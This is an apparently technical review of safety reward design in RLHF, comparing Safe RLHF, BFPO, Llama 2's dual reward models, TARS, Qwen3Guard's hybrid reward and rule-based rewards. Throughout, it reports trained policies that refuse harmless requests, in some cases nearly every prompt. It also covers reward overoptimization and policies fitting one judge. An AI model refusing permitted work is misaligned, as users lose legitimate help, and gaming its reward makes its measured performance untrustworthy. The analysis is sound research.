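In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to stop training from pushing a reward past the point where it is useful. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other text measures to stand in for true quality.

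When they trained on either reward alone, true quality rose and then fell, as in the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues. They called the reward at the peak the proxy point. The two rewards were correlated, so the best pair of values for joint training differed from the two separate peaks.

The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its target, the proxy point. Its multipliers could become negative, so the policy's score fell if a reward went past its target. This version reached higher true quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers gave PPO ten trial runs to find good weights. It was also more stable when they trained three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

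A two-sided target of this kind could address a weakness of Safe RLHF, whose multiplier shrinks but stays positive after the policy meets the limit. The policy therefore still earns a little extra score for reducing predicted harm further. With a two-sided target, it would lose score if its harmlessness rose far beyond the normal range, as happened in Anthropic's first runs. However, Moskovitz and colleagues did not test safety or refusals, and their method needs some measurement of true quality to find the scores at which quality peaks. For borderline prompts, that means asking people or a trusted judge whether the answers are useful.

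### One supervised loss instead of two scorers

Safe RLHF is expensive because each round needs new labels, two new scorers and a reinforcement-learning run. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, replaced all this with one stage of supervised training. Their method, BFPO, uses pairs of answers with a helpfulness ranking and a safety label for each answer. It converts these into a target:

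target = 1.5 × (1 if the more helpful answer is safe) − 0.5 × (1 if the less helpful answer is safe) − α.

Training raises the odds of the more helpful answer if the target is positive and lowers them if it is negative, by an amount that depends on the target's size. The constant α, unrelated to the step size in Safe RLHF, sets the balance between helpfulness and safety.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target at α = 0.5 | Target at α = 0.9 |
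|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 | −1.4 |

A pair made up of a useful, harmless answer and a refusal falls in the second row, so BFPO favours the useful answer. If someone wrongly labels that answer unsafe, the pair moves to the last row and BFPO favours the refusal twice as strongly.

Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to general instructions with those of a reference model. The model trained with BFPO won 13.3% of these comparisons, and 95.2% of its answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful content were harmless. The model trained with direct preference optimisation on the same mixture scored 14.7% and 39.7%. IPO, a related supervised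 method, came much closer to BFPO, with 13.2% and 89.8%.

Training only on the safer answers from PKU-SafeRLHF raised harmlessness to 96.9% but lowered the AlpacaEval score to 4.3%. Raising α in BFPO from 0.5 to 0.9 had a similar effect. At 0.9, BFPO barely distinguishes a useful safe answer from a useless one, and harmlessness rose by 1.4 points while the AlpacaEval score fell from 13.3% to 7.2%.

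Beaver-v3 won only 1% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, but it started from an older, weaker model, so we can't attribute this result to Safe RLHF. Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

Another low-compute alternative leaves the policy unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) first finds a suitable multiplier, then uses reward and cost together to choose among the policy's sampled answers. This method still relies on the cost model to identify harmful answers.

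### A second limit for refusals

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, used GRPO to train a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which takes both images and text. Han set a 10% limit on harmful answers and a separate 10% limit on refusals of harmless requests, each with its own multiplier, and reported both rates after training.

The scorer was a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model that estimated the probabilities that an answer gave real help with a harmful request, that it declined or deflected, and that it usefully addressed the request. On harmless prompts, the basic reward weighted usefulness at 65% and not refusing at 35%.

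Limits of this kind fail if the scorer's average is wrong, even if it ranks answers well. On harmless training prompts, Han's scorer estimated an average refusal probability of 18%, but the labelled rate was 2%. With that 16-point error, the estimate could meet the 10% limit only if the true rate were −6%. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising even though the policy rarely refused these prompts, and the resulting pressure against refusing largely cancelled the limit on harm.

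A cost model that overestimates harm would instead push the policy towards refusals. Han corrected the averages with a curve that preserves the order of the scores, fitted to about 200 labelled answers for each question the scorer had to judge. The uncorrected scores still supplied the basic reward.

Another failure came from how standard GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. On a harmful prompt, the multiplier enlarges the differences between those rewards, but the rescaling cancels this out, so the harm multiplier rose above 3 without making the policy any safer. The successful runs standardised the basic reward and the penalty separately before applying the multiplier.

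The table compares the results on 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless prompts that look risky. The trained results are averages of three runs.

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals of harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Two limits, raw scores | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Two limits, corrected scores | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Safety instructions, no training | 5.0 | 25 |

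The corrected limits made the policy about as safe as written safety instructions did, with far fewer refusals of harmless prompts. The policy still refused harmless prompts about three times as often as it did with standard GRPO (4.0% versus 1.3%). Han also reports a refusal rate of at most 2% across 400 harmless prompts, but 300 of these come from a test on which the policies refused less than 1%.

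The refusal limit did little to produce the 4% rate. The limit was 10%, so its multiplier stayed at zero in the corrected runs. The only direct pressure against over-refusal came from the basic reward, which favoured useful answers to harmless prompts. A 2% limit would have tested whether a constraint can lower the rate further.

The same judge model supplied the labels for the correction and measured the final results. A variant of the method that used labels from a different model reduced harm by a similar amount, which makes it less likely that the policy had just adapted to one judge. A second judge model, which was given the images, measured over-refusal at between 3% and 7%. The main judge classified each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful answer, so a vague but harmless reply could count as safe.

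## What happens when the prompt decides which reward model is used?

Safe RLHF combined a helpfulness score and a harm score for every answer. A simpler design sorts the prompts, then uses the safety scorer for answers to risky prompts and the helpfulness scorer for the rest, so the developer has no multiplier to tune. Its weakness is that prompts can be sorted wrongly. If a harmless prompt is put in the risky group, usefulness no longer adds to an answer's score, and a refusal may score highest.

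Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, is the best-documented early example. Later projects kept the idea but handled borderline prompts differently.

### Why Meta trained two reward models

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred it. They did this separately for helpfulness and safety, under different guidelines, and produced about 1.4 million comparisons in all. Meta then trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. According to *Llama 2*, this made the task easier, because a single model would have had to tell dangerous prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better answer. Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model, because a reward model that knew less than the chat model might reward invented facts.

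Each model also learned from some of the other's data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of data from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model trained on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. That 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, which can teach a scorer to prefer a good answer to a needless refusal. The safety data included Anthropic's red-team comparisons. Chehbouni and colleagues later judged only about 12% of the preferred replies in those comparisons acceptable.

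Annotators also marked each answer in the safety set as safe or unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed people would also find the safer answer better. Labelling errors can therefore bias the data towards refusals. If an annotator wrongly marked a useful answer as unsafe, its comparison with a refusal was kept only if the annotator preferred the refusal.

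The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each model agreed with the human choice. Meta's "clear" comparisons are those in which the annotator called one answer significantly better.

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta safety, clear | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Meta helpfulness, all | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Meta helpfulness, clear | 64.6 | 80.7 |
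| Anthropic harmless | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Anthropic helpful | 55.4 | 72.0 |

Each model did better on its own kind of data, but the gap was much larger on helpfulness data. Where one answer was significantly better, the helpfulness model was only 4 points behind the safety model on Meta's safety comparisons, while the safety model was 16 points behind on the helpfulness comparisons. The safety model was right on only 65% of those helpfulness comparisons, so it gives poor guidance on usefulness, and sending it a harmless prompt is a serious mistake.

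### The switching rule

Both models give scores between 0 and 1. Write S(x, y) for the safety score of answer y to prompt x, and H(x, y) for the helpfulness score. During PPO, Meta used

R(x, y) = S(x, y) if x carries a risk tag or S(x, y) < 0.15,

R(x, y) = H(x, y) otherwise.

The tag marks prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. The threshold is a second check for answers that look unsafe even though the prompt has no tag.

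Meta then applied the logit function, log(R / (1 − R)), which converts scores between 0 and 1 back to an unbounded scale. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.15 becomes about −1.7, and 0.98 becomes about 3.9. Next, Meta whitened the scores, which normally means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Finally, it subtracted the KL penalty, with β set to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

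In one published example, a user asked how a Ponzi scheme operates and how its masterminds set it up. The model explained the scheme step by step and added that it is illegal. This answer scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward would be 0.21 if the prompt were tagged, but 0.98 if it were not, because 0.21 is above the threshold.

*Llama 2* gives no scores for a refusal of the Ponzi question, but a refusal to explain how to sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. If a refusal of the Ponzi question scored the same, then after the logit step, the explanation would score 5.3 points higher than the refusal when the tag is absent and 4.3 points lower when it is present.

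### What the threshold catches and misses

On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold had a recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.89. The recall means that out of 100 unsafe answers, 55 score below the threshold and are flagged, and 45 are missed. The precision means that 89% of flagged answers are unsafe. The threshold therefore flags about 62 answers in total (55 / 0.89), and about 7 of those are safe.

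On an untagged prompt, the 45 missed answers receive their helpfulness score, which may be high. Meta therefore relied heavily on the tags to keep harmful answers from being rewarded, which is a reason to tag prompts generously.

Seven false alarms matter more than they would if unsafe answers were rare in the data. About 44% of all the answers in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about 127 safe answers for every 100 unsafe ones, so the false-alarm rate was a little over 5%.

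Where unsafe answers are rare, a 5% false-positive rate would produce mostly false alarms. If one answer in 100 were unsafe, the threshold would correctly flag 55 out of 10,000 answers and wrongly flag about 530. The false-positive rate is probably much lower on everyday prompts, because a recipe is easier to recognise as safe than a careful reply to a red-team prompt, but borderline prompts are more like the test set.

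However, a flagged answer can still score higher than a refusal. On an untagged prompt, a flagged answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets about −1.8 after the logit step, while a refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.07 gets about −2.6. The two scores come from models that weren't trained to share a scale, so the ranking of flagged answers against refusals is partly arbitrary.

### When a harmless prompt carries the tag

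Meta counted a broad range of prompts as risky. Its annotators wrote prompts about crime, hateful or harmful activities, and "unqualified advice", which covers medical, legal and financial questions. The published safety-evaluation prompts include "how can I find out if i have cancer?" and a question about buying a car with $20,000 of credit-card debt. Both questions have harmless and useful answers. If Meta tagged similar prompts for training, the safety score alone would have determined how the policy learned to answer them.

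In another example, a user who was going to take part in a comedy roast asked for some "hilariously spicy" jokes. Meta published answers from models trained with increasing amounts of safety data, along with the answers' scores. The last two columns apply the switching rule to those scores.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward with tag | Reward without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, with a note not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
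| Jokes about wrinkles, with a similar note | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Objection, then a few mild jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Refusal, with general tips on humour | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Refusal, with similar tips | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Without the tag, the jokes about wrinkles get the highest reward. With it, a refusal that contains no jokes gets the highest reward, just ahead of the reply that objects first and then offers mild jokes. A policy trained on the tagged version would learn to give stock advice, even though the safety model gives the mild jokes almost the same score.

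A small lead can still matter because the KL penalty was weak. After the logit step, the refusal leads the mild jokes by 0.44 points. Even if whitening reduced that lead to 0.1, the exact optimum at β = 0.01 would multiply the odds of the refusal over the jokes by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Meta stopped after 200 to 400 iterations, so the real policy would have moved in the same direction, but much less.

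The safety model did not always favour refusals. When a user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her for a slice, a playful acceptance scored 0.74 for safety and a prim refusal 0.70. But when a user asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like, the safety score rose from 0.53 to 0.92 as the answers went from guesses about a stir-fry to lectures on consent. None of the six published answers identified the dessert.

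Meta also sorted prompts for a training step called safety context distillation. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a prompt, generated an answer, and then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. Doing this with ordinary prompts led to more false refusals, so Meta limited it to adversarial ones. Even on those prompts, some good answers became vague. One user asked whether the Republican Party's elephant meant that its members were fat and lazy. The model's original answer traced the symbol to the cartoonist Thomas Nast, but its distilled answer lectured the user on stereotypes without explaining the elephant.

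As a safeguard, Meta kept a distilled answer only if the safety model scored it above the original. This protects answers that were already very safe, but because the check ignores usefulness, a vaguer answer can still replace a useful one if it scores slightly higher for safety.

### How much the false refusals prove

In Meta's experiment with increasing amounts of safety data, false refusals on the 210 borderline prompts rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 prompts to 57. On ordinary prompts, they rose only from one to eight. More than half of the final rate on borderline prompts was already present before Meta added most of the safety data.

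*Llama 2* describes the experiment as a change to the RLHF stage, but it cites the supervised fine-tuning recipe, which trains the pretrained model for two epochs. Either way, Meta varied the data and not the rule for switching between reward models. The results are good evidence that safety data increases false refusals, but they don't measure how many of those refusals came from scoring harmless prompts for safety alone.

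Meta also introduced the switching rule only in the final RLHF version of the model, when it added PPO to rejection sampling. The first four versions used only rejection sampling, in which Meta sampled several answers, picked the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it.

### One reward model with different instructions

The developers of InternLM2, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, wanted to avoid running several reward models because PPO already needs four models, which in this case were all the same size. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a single conditional reward model that reads an instruction along with the prompt and answer. The instruction depends on the kind of prompt, so the same network can apply different standards to a poem, a piece of code and a conversation.

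The reward model learned from up to 2.4 million comparisons, each paired with the instruction for its field. During PPO, the developers added the matching instruction before scoring an answer. The policy did not receive this instruction, so it had to infer how to behave from the user's request alone.

Bai and colleagues had suspected that Anthropic's mixed reward models chose between standards in a similar way without being instructed to. A written instruction lets the developer make that choice and check it. The scorer can also apply what it has learned about good writing or accurate facts to every type of prompt. But a wrong instruction has the same effect as a wrong tag. If a borderline question comes with an instruction to judge safety above all, the scorer will apply the wrong standard, however well it interprets the question.

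InternLM2's training also kept scores between −5 and 5 by adding the term −log(r + 5) − log(5 − r) to the loss for each score r. The term is smallest at r = 0, so it pulls the scores for every prompt towards zero and removes much of the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. This helps when one batch contains prompts with different instructions.

### Does splitting the reward reduce refusals?

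TARS, Kim and colleagues' training method for reasoning models, chooses the reward by the type of prompt, without a threshold. Answers to harmful prompts receive the moderation-based safety reward. In an early version, this reward had led the model to refuse to explain how to shoot a goal in football. Answers to harmless prompts receive a score from a general reward model, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A badly formatted answer gets zero reward in either case. TARS groups prompts by their source, so it doesn't need a classifier to sort them during training.

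The harmless group includes borderline prompts from OR-Bench, which the researchers call ambiguous prompts. Llama 2's scheme might well have given such a prompt a risk tag, but TARS rewards the policy for helping with it. When harmful prompts made up 50%, 70% or 90% of the training set, including ambiguous prompts among the harmless ones reduced refusals on XSTest without making the policy less safe.

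Kim and colleagues also tested whether the split was necessary, by using the general reward model to score answers to harmful prompts too. They compared the policies by how often they resisted attacks and how often they answered XSTest's safe prompts. The trade-off was nearly the same with both approaches, so at a given level of safety the split did little to reduce refusals. But the split did allow a wider range of policies. By varying the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, the researchers could produce safer policies, which also refused more often.

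This suggests that the choice of prompts matters more than the number of scorers, at least for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The result also depends on the general reward model already scoring a refusal higher when it is the better answer. A reward model that only rewarded helpfulness would have trained the policy to comply with harmful requests.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, found a larger benefit from treating the two kinds of prompt differently. Their reward model scores each answer for safety, utility and honesty. On harmful prompts, only the safety score counts. On harmless prompts, the reward is

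min( safety, (safety + utility + honesty) / 3 ).

Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.8 for honesty, while a useful answer scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. On safety alone, the refusal scores 0.1 higher. Under the formula, the refusal gets 0.6 and the useful answer gets 0.8. The minimum also stops a dangerous answer from making up for its low safety score by being useful. A false alarm can still reverse the result. If the scorer wrongly put the useful answer's safety at 0.5, that answer would get only 0.5, which is below the refusal's 0.6.

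The researchers added a second KL penalty that applies only to harmless prompts and keeps the policy close to its behaviour before safety training. They removed the two measures in turn from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and counted its refusals of XSTest's safe prompts.

| Separate reward for harmless prompts | Extra KL penalty on harmless prompts | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.4 |
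| No | Yes | 7.8 |
| Yes | No | 6.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2 |

Either measure alone roughly halved the refusals, and both together nearly eliminated them. However, the version in the top row also trained on written safe answers and discarded the least informative samples. Ordinary GRPO refused only 2.0% of the same prompts, so the two measures mostly removed refusals that other parts of the method had caused. The safety figures also look inconsistent. The version that refused 14.4% has an average error of 2.36%. The full method's average covers four tests, including XSTest, and if this average covers the same four, the 14.4% alone would make it at least 3.6%.

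The main results for another model, an 8-billion-parameter one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, are stronger evidence. Ordinary GRPO raised its refusals of safe prompts from 0.4% to 25.6%, while the full method left them at 0.4%. The full method also produced fewer harmful answers than GRPO on two of the three safety tests and slightly more on the third. Chen and colleagues used the same training data for both models, so how much safety training increases refusals of harmless requests must depend partly on the model.

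### An extra reward for sensitive prompts

A reward can also give points specifically for answering a sensitive prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models that can look up written safety rules before they answer. The reinforcement learning used harmful prompts and sensitive prompts, which are harmless requests with alarming wording. The guard model Qwen3Guard checked whether each answer was safe and whether it complied with the request. The rewards, excluding penalties for formatting and faulty look-ups, are as follows.

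| Label on the prompt | Safe, useful answer | Refusal | Compliant answer judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On a sensitive prompt, an answer that the guard model wrongly judges unsafe still earns a reward of 1.0, while a refusal earns 0.5. No false-alarm rate is therefore high enough to favour refusing, whereas a rate above 4% was enough in the toy model of an overcautious scorer.

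This protection depends on labelling prompts correctly. If a harmless prompt is labelled harmful, a useful answer and a refusal can both earn 1.5, but only the useful answer risks a false alarm, so any false-alarm rate above zero favours refusing. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a harmful prompt is labelled sensitive, an unsafe answer earns twice as much as a refusal, and training teaches the policy to comply.

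The models first learned from worked examples by a larger model, which made them much safer but also more evasive. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on hard borderline prompts from OR-Bench rose from 15.1% to 43.8%. Reinforcement learning then cut that rate to 5.2%, while the average safety score rose from 97.2% to 99.0%. On XSTest's safe prompts, the refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 12.4%, then fell to 5.6%, still above the original rate.

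The larger gain on OR-Bench is less surprising given that the sensitive training prompts came from the same collection. Qwen3Guard judged both the training answers and the final results, so the policy may have adapted to Qwen3Guard's standard. Wang and colleagues also modified GRPO to discourage unnecessary look-ups, but this change doesn't explain the drop in refusals. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the average refusal rate across five tests fell from 16.3% to 4.4% with ordinary GRPO and to 6.0% with the modified version.

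Other recent designs reward different things on harmless prompts that look risky. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), GPT-4o judges whether the answer recognises the harmless intent behind sensitive wording and gives real help. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a separate reward model based on refusal. This is a narrower target, because an answer can be too vague to be useful without being a refusal.

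*SAVeR²* (2026) also rewards the reasoning before the answer. On harmful prompts, the policy earns a reward for a safety analysis that supports refusing. On harmless look-alikes, it follows the same structure but has to conclude that the request is not malicious and should get an answer. This could teach the policy to tell the two apart itself, which it must do after training, when requests come without labels. But a mislabelled prompt trains the policy to justify the wrong conclusion as well as to give the wrong answer.

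### Rewards that spill over

Choosing the reward by prompt type separates the rewards but not the policy, because the same network answers every prompt. Kim and Kumar (2026) saw this in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to consider harmful interpretations before giving a safe answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded safety in the answer and, up to a limit, harmful content in the reasoning. On harmless prompts, they rewarded only helpfulness.

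When the two rewards for harmful prompts were added together, the model's reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. The researchers solved this by applying one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer. The resulting model, SEAR, had a combined score of 0.930 for resisting attacks and complying with harmless requests, compared with 0.892 for a version trained with rewards only for final answers and 0.909 for a TARS model with 7 billion parameters.

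All three used different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, so the split doesn't explain SEAR's lead. The combined score is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours uneven results. For example, rates of 100% and 80% give 0.906, while two rates of 90% give 0.900. SEAR's lead of 0.02 over the larger model is therefore modest evidence of a better balance.

The riskiest use of a prompt label is to reverse the reward. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) studies policies whose answers pass through a safety filter before they reach the user. In one experiment, a classifier estimated the probability that a prompt was unsafe. The reward was higher for safer answers when the estimate was below 50%, and higher for answers that looked more unsafe when it was above 50%, on the theory that the filter would catch blatantly unsafe answers more easily. A small change in the estimate near 50% could therefore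 reverse the reward.

Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and helpfulness scores fell by 0.22 to 0.25 in all four. The policies refused fewer unsafe prompts and wrote more explicit answers, some of which the filter missed. The filter also blocked more answers overall, which left users with less help.

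## Can refusal penalties and written rules correct an overcautious scorer?

A policy can learn to refuse almost everything if a guard model's verdict is its only reward. Alibaba's Qwen team showed this in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). They also trained the same starting model with a reward that combined the guard's verdict with a penalty for refusals. This second policy refused less often than the starting model and gave far fewer unsafe answers.

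The starting model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters and can write out its reasoning before it answers. Both rewards relied on Qwen3Guard, which labels a text safe, unsafe or controversial and also reports whether an answer is a refusal. The guard-only reward was

r = 1 if the reasoning and the answer are both safe, and r = 0 otherwise.

A controversial label, meant for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on the developer's rules, earned nothing. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness model, WorldPM-HelpSteer2. If W is that model's score for the answer, the reward was

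r = min(−10, W) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe,

r = min(−5, W) if the answer is a refusal,

r = W otherwise.

An unsafe answer could score at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, while a safe answer that engaged with the request kept its full helpfulness score.

The training prompts were all harmful requests, some disguised, from the public collection WildJailbreak. The team sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the policy would have learned little from those prompts.

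The table gives the results in per cent. WildGuard, another developer's guard model, counted refusals and judged safety, and a much larger Qwen model also judged safety as a check. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's responses on general requests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Reasoning | Reward | Refusals | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
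|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Original model | 12.9 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Off | Guard-only | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| Off | Hybrid | 5.3 | 98.1 | 86.5 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| On | Original model | 6.5 | 59.0 | 43.8 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
| On | Guard-only | 95.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
| On | Hybrid | 6.2 | 97.4 | 83.4 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

The guard-only result matches the toy model of refusal, because under this reward a refusal almost always scores as high as the best possible answer. Feng and colleagues also describe guard models that rate responses as safer when they are worded like refusals, which would make refusing an even more reliable way to get a high reward.

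Without reasoning, the guard-only policy refused nearly every prompt in the safety test, but its scores on general tests barely changed. It did slightly better than the original on GPQA and lost one point on Arena-Hard. The hybrid policy lost more when it reasoned first, with its GPQA score falling from 55.9% to 51.2%.

The refusal rates don't measure over-refusal directly, because the test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. If the rates cover all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only policy without reasoning refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 of those could have been harmful, so it refused at least 135 benign prompts, or 64% of the benign set. With reasoning, it refused at least about half of the benign set.

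The hybrid policy's 5.3% refusal rate does not support such a conclusion. It amounts to about 117 refusals, which could all be of harmful prompts or could include more than half of the benign prompts. The experiment therefore shows that the guard-only reward caused severe over-refusal, but not whether the hybrid policy refused fewer benign prompts than the original model.

### Answering without the harmful part

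The hybrid policy could refuse rarely and still be safe because many harmful requests can be answered harmlessly without a refusal. In the team's published example, a user asks how someone might stage a grandmother's fall down the stairs, supposedly for a thriller. The original model's answer included a rigged staircase, planted evidence and a cover-up. The hybrid policy gave advice about the character's motive, red herrings and the consequences of the crime, but left out any method.

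The reward made such answers worth attempting. Suppose a safe, engaged answer has a helpfulness score of 0, an unsafe one scores −10, and a refusal scores −5. Answering then scores higher on average than refusing, as long as the guard model judges fewer than half the answers unsafe.

This calculation depends on the scale of the helpfulness scores, because the caps are fixed numbers. If the helpfulness model scored every answer to some prompt below −10, neither cap would change anything, and the most helpful answer would score highest even if it was dangerous. If it gave a safe but unimpressive answer −6, a refusal at −5 would still score higher. The caps work as intended only if the helpfulness scores are usually well above −5.

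A blanket penalty also discourages correct refusals. Some requests, such as one for a working plan to poison a relative, have no part that a policy can safely fulfil. The best response may be a short, clear refusal, but the hybrid reward can give a higher score to a reply that appears to cooperate while saying nothing dangerous. Even the thriller advice is rather evasive, since the user asked for a plot and got general tips on storytelling.

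Partial answers are also harder to judge than refusals. The two safety judges were only 0.3 points apart for the guard-only policy, but for the hybrid policy they were 12 points apart without reasoning and 14 with it. The larger model classified 13.5% to 16.6% of the hybrid policy's answers as unsafe. Some answers that appear safe may therefore contain harm that a guard model fails to detect.

The refusal detector sometimes mistakes answers for refusals. On one public test, about one in six responses that Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version flagged as refusals was not one. During training, such errors would penalise useful answers that merely sound cautious.

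The hybrid reward also penalises unsafe reasoning, which may be another drawback. Kim and Kumar argue that models tend to refuse by default when their reasoning avoids every unsafe interpretation, because they never work out whether the harmful reading is correct.

### Refusal rewards that depend on the prompt

A developer can avoid penalising correct refusals by rewarding refusal of harmful prompts and penalising refusal of harmless ones. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) gave the policy h points for a safe answer and subtracted h for an unsafe or controversial one. It also added f points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and subtracted f otherwise. Qwen3Guard determined whether each answer was safe and whether it was a refusal. With h and f both set to 1 for illustration, the totals are as follows.

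| Type of prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Answer judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Let h and f be the weights on harm and refusal, and let q be the guard model's false-alarm rate on a harmless prompt. Answering then scores h + f − 2qh on average, and refusing scores h − f, so answering is better whenever q is below f/h. With equal weights, answering is better at any false-alarm rate below 100%. If harm counted five times as much as refusal, refusing would be better at any rate above 20%.

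On harmful prompts, this reward gives a safe answer that engages with the request, such as the thriller advice, two points less than a refusal, so the policy learns to refuse outright. Wen and colleagues' approach suits a developer who wants clear refusals, and the Qwen team's suits one who wants the model to give as much safe help as possible.

Wen and colleagues trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, which a second model rewrote to disguise them. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the policy answered harmfully and the percentage of harmless requests that it answered, before and after training.

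| Model | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 → 14.7 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 90.8 → 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3 → 7.6 | 100 → 94.4 | 93.6 → 88.8 |

The two smaller models became much safer with little change in over-refusal, but the largest refused almost twice as many of XSTest's safe prompts as before. Qwen3Guard supplied the training reward and also judged these tests, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

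The refusal reward also needed suitable training prompts. When Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the original, plainly worded prompts, it answered 99.6% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 49.6% of the disguised harmless requests. It had apparently learned to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse.

Other recent methods add conditions to the refusal reward. *SAVeR²* checks that the policy's reasoning and answer agree, so a policy that concludes a request is harmless gains nothing by refusing it. Wang and colleagues modelled their reward for sensitive prompts on the Rule-Based Rewards that OpenAI published in 2024.

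### The labels that made a policy refuse everything

OpenAI's researchers had good reason to look for an alternative to human labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which experienced annotators followed detailed instructions to rate four answers to each safety-related prompt from 1 to 7. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and a much larger set of helpfulness comparisons. The language model trained with that reward model gave no unsafe answers in their tests, but it refused every prompt it should have answered.

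They traced the problem to the answers the annotators had compared. The instructions asked for varied answers but didn't require a refusal among the bad answers to harmless prompts. Only a third of the harmless prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. On harmless prompts, the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training set, but this imbalance still made the policy refuse everything.

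Mu and colleagues then replaced one poor answer to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. These bad refusals changed the reward model enough that a policy trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything. They used this policy as the human-feedback baseline for their own method.

Because the instructions were unclear, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number when users mentioned self-harm, even though the number would not have helped users outside the US. A reward model trained on these rankings could learn to give high scores to answers with that number, wherever the user lived.

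### Turning written rules into a reward

Earlier systems also used rules. For Sparrow, its 2022 dialogue assistant, DeepMind trained a second reward model to read a rule along with the conversation and estimate whether the assistant had broken the rule. Mu and colleagues note that this took more than 14,000 conversations labelled by people.

OpenAI instead used a language model as the judge. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early version of GPT-4 refused innocuous requests and hedged too much. During PPO, OpenAI used GPT-4, without training it for the task, to classify the policy's answers according to written rubrics. The policy earned an extra reward for refusing prompts known to request harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

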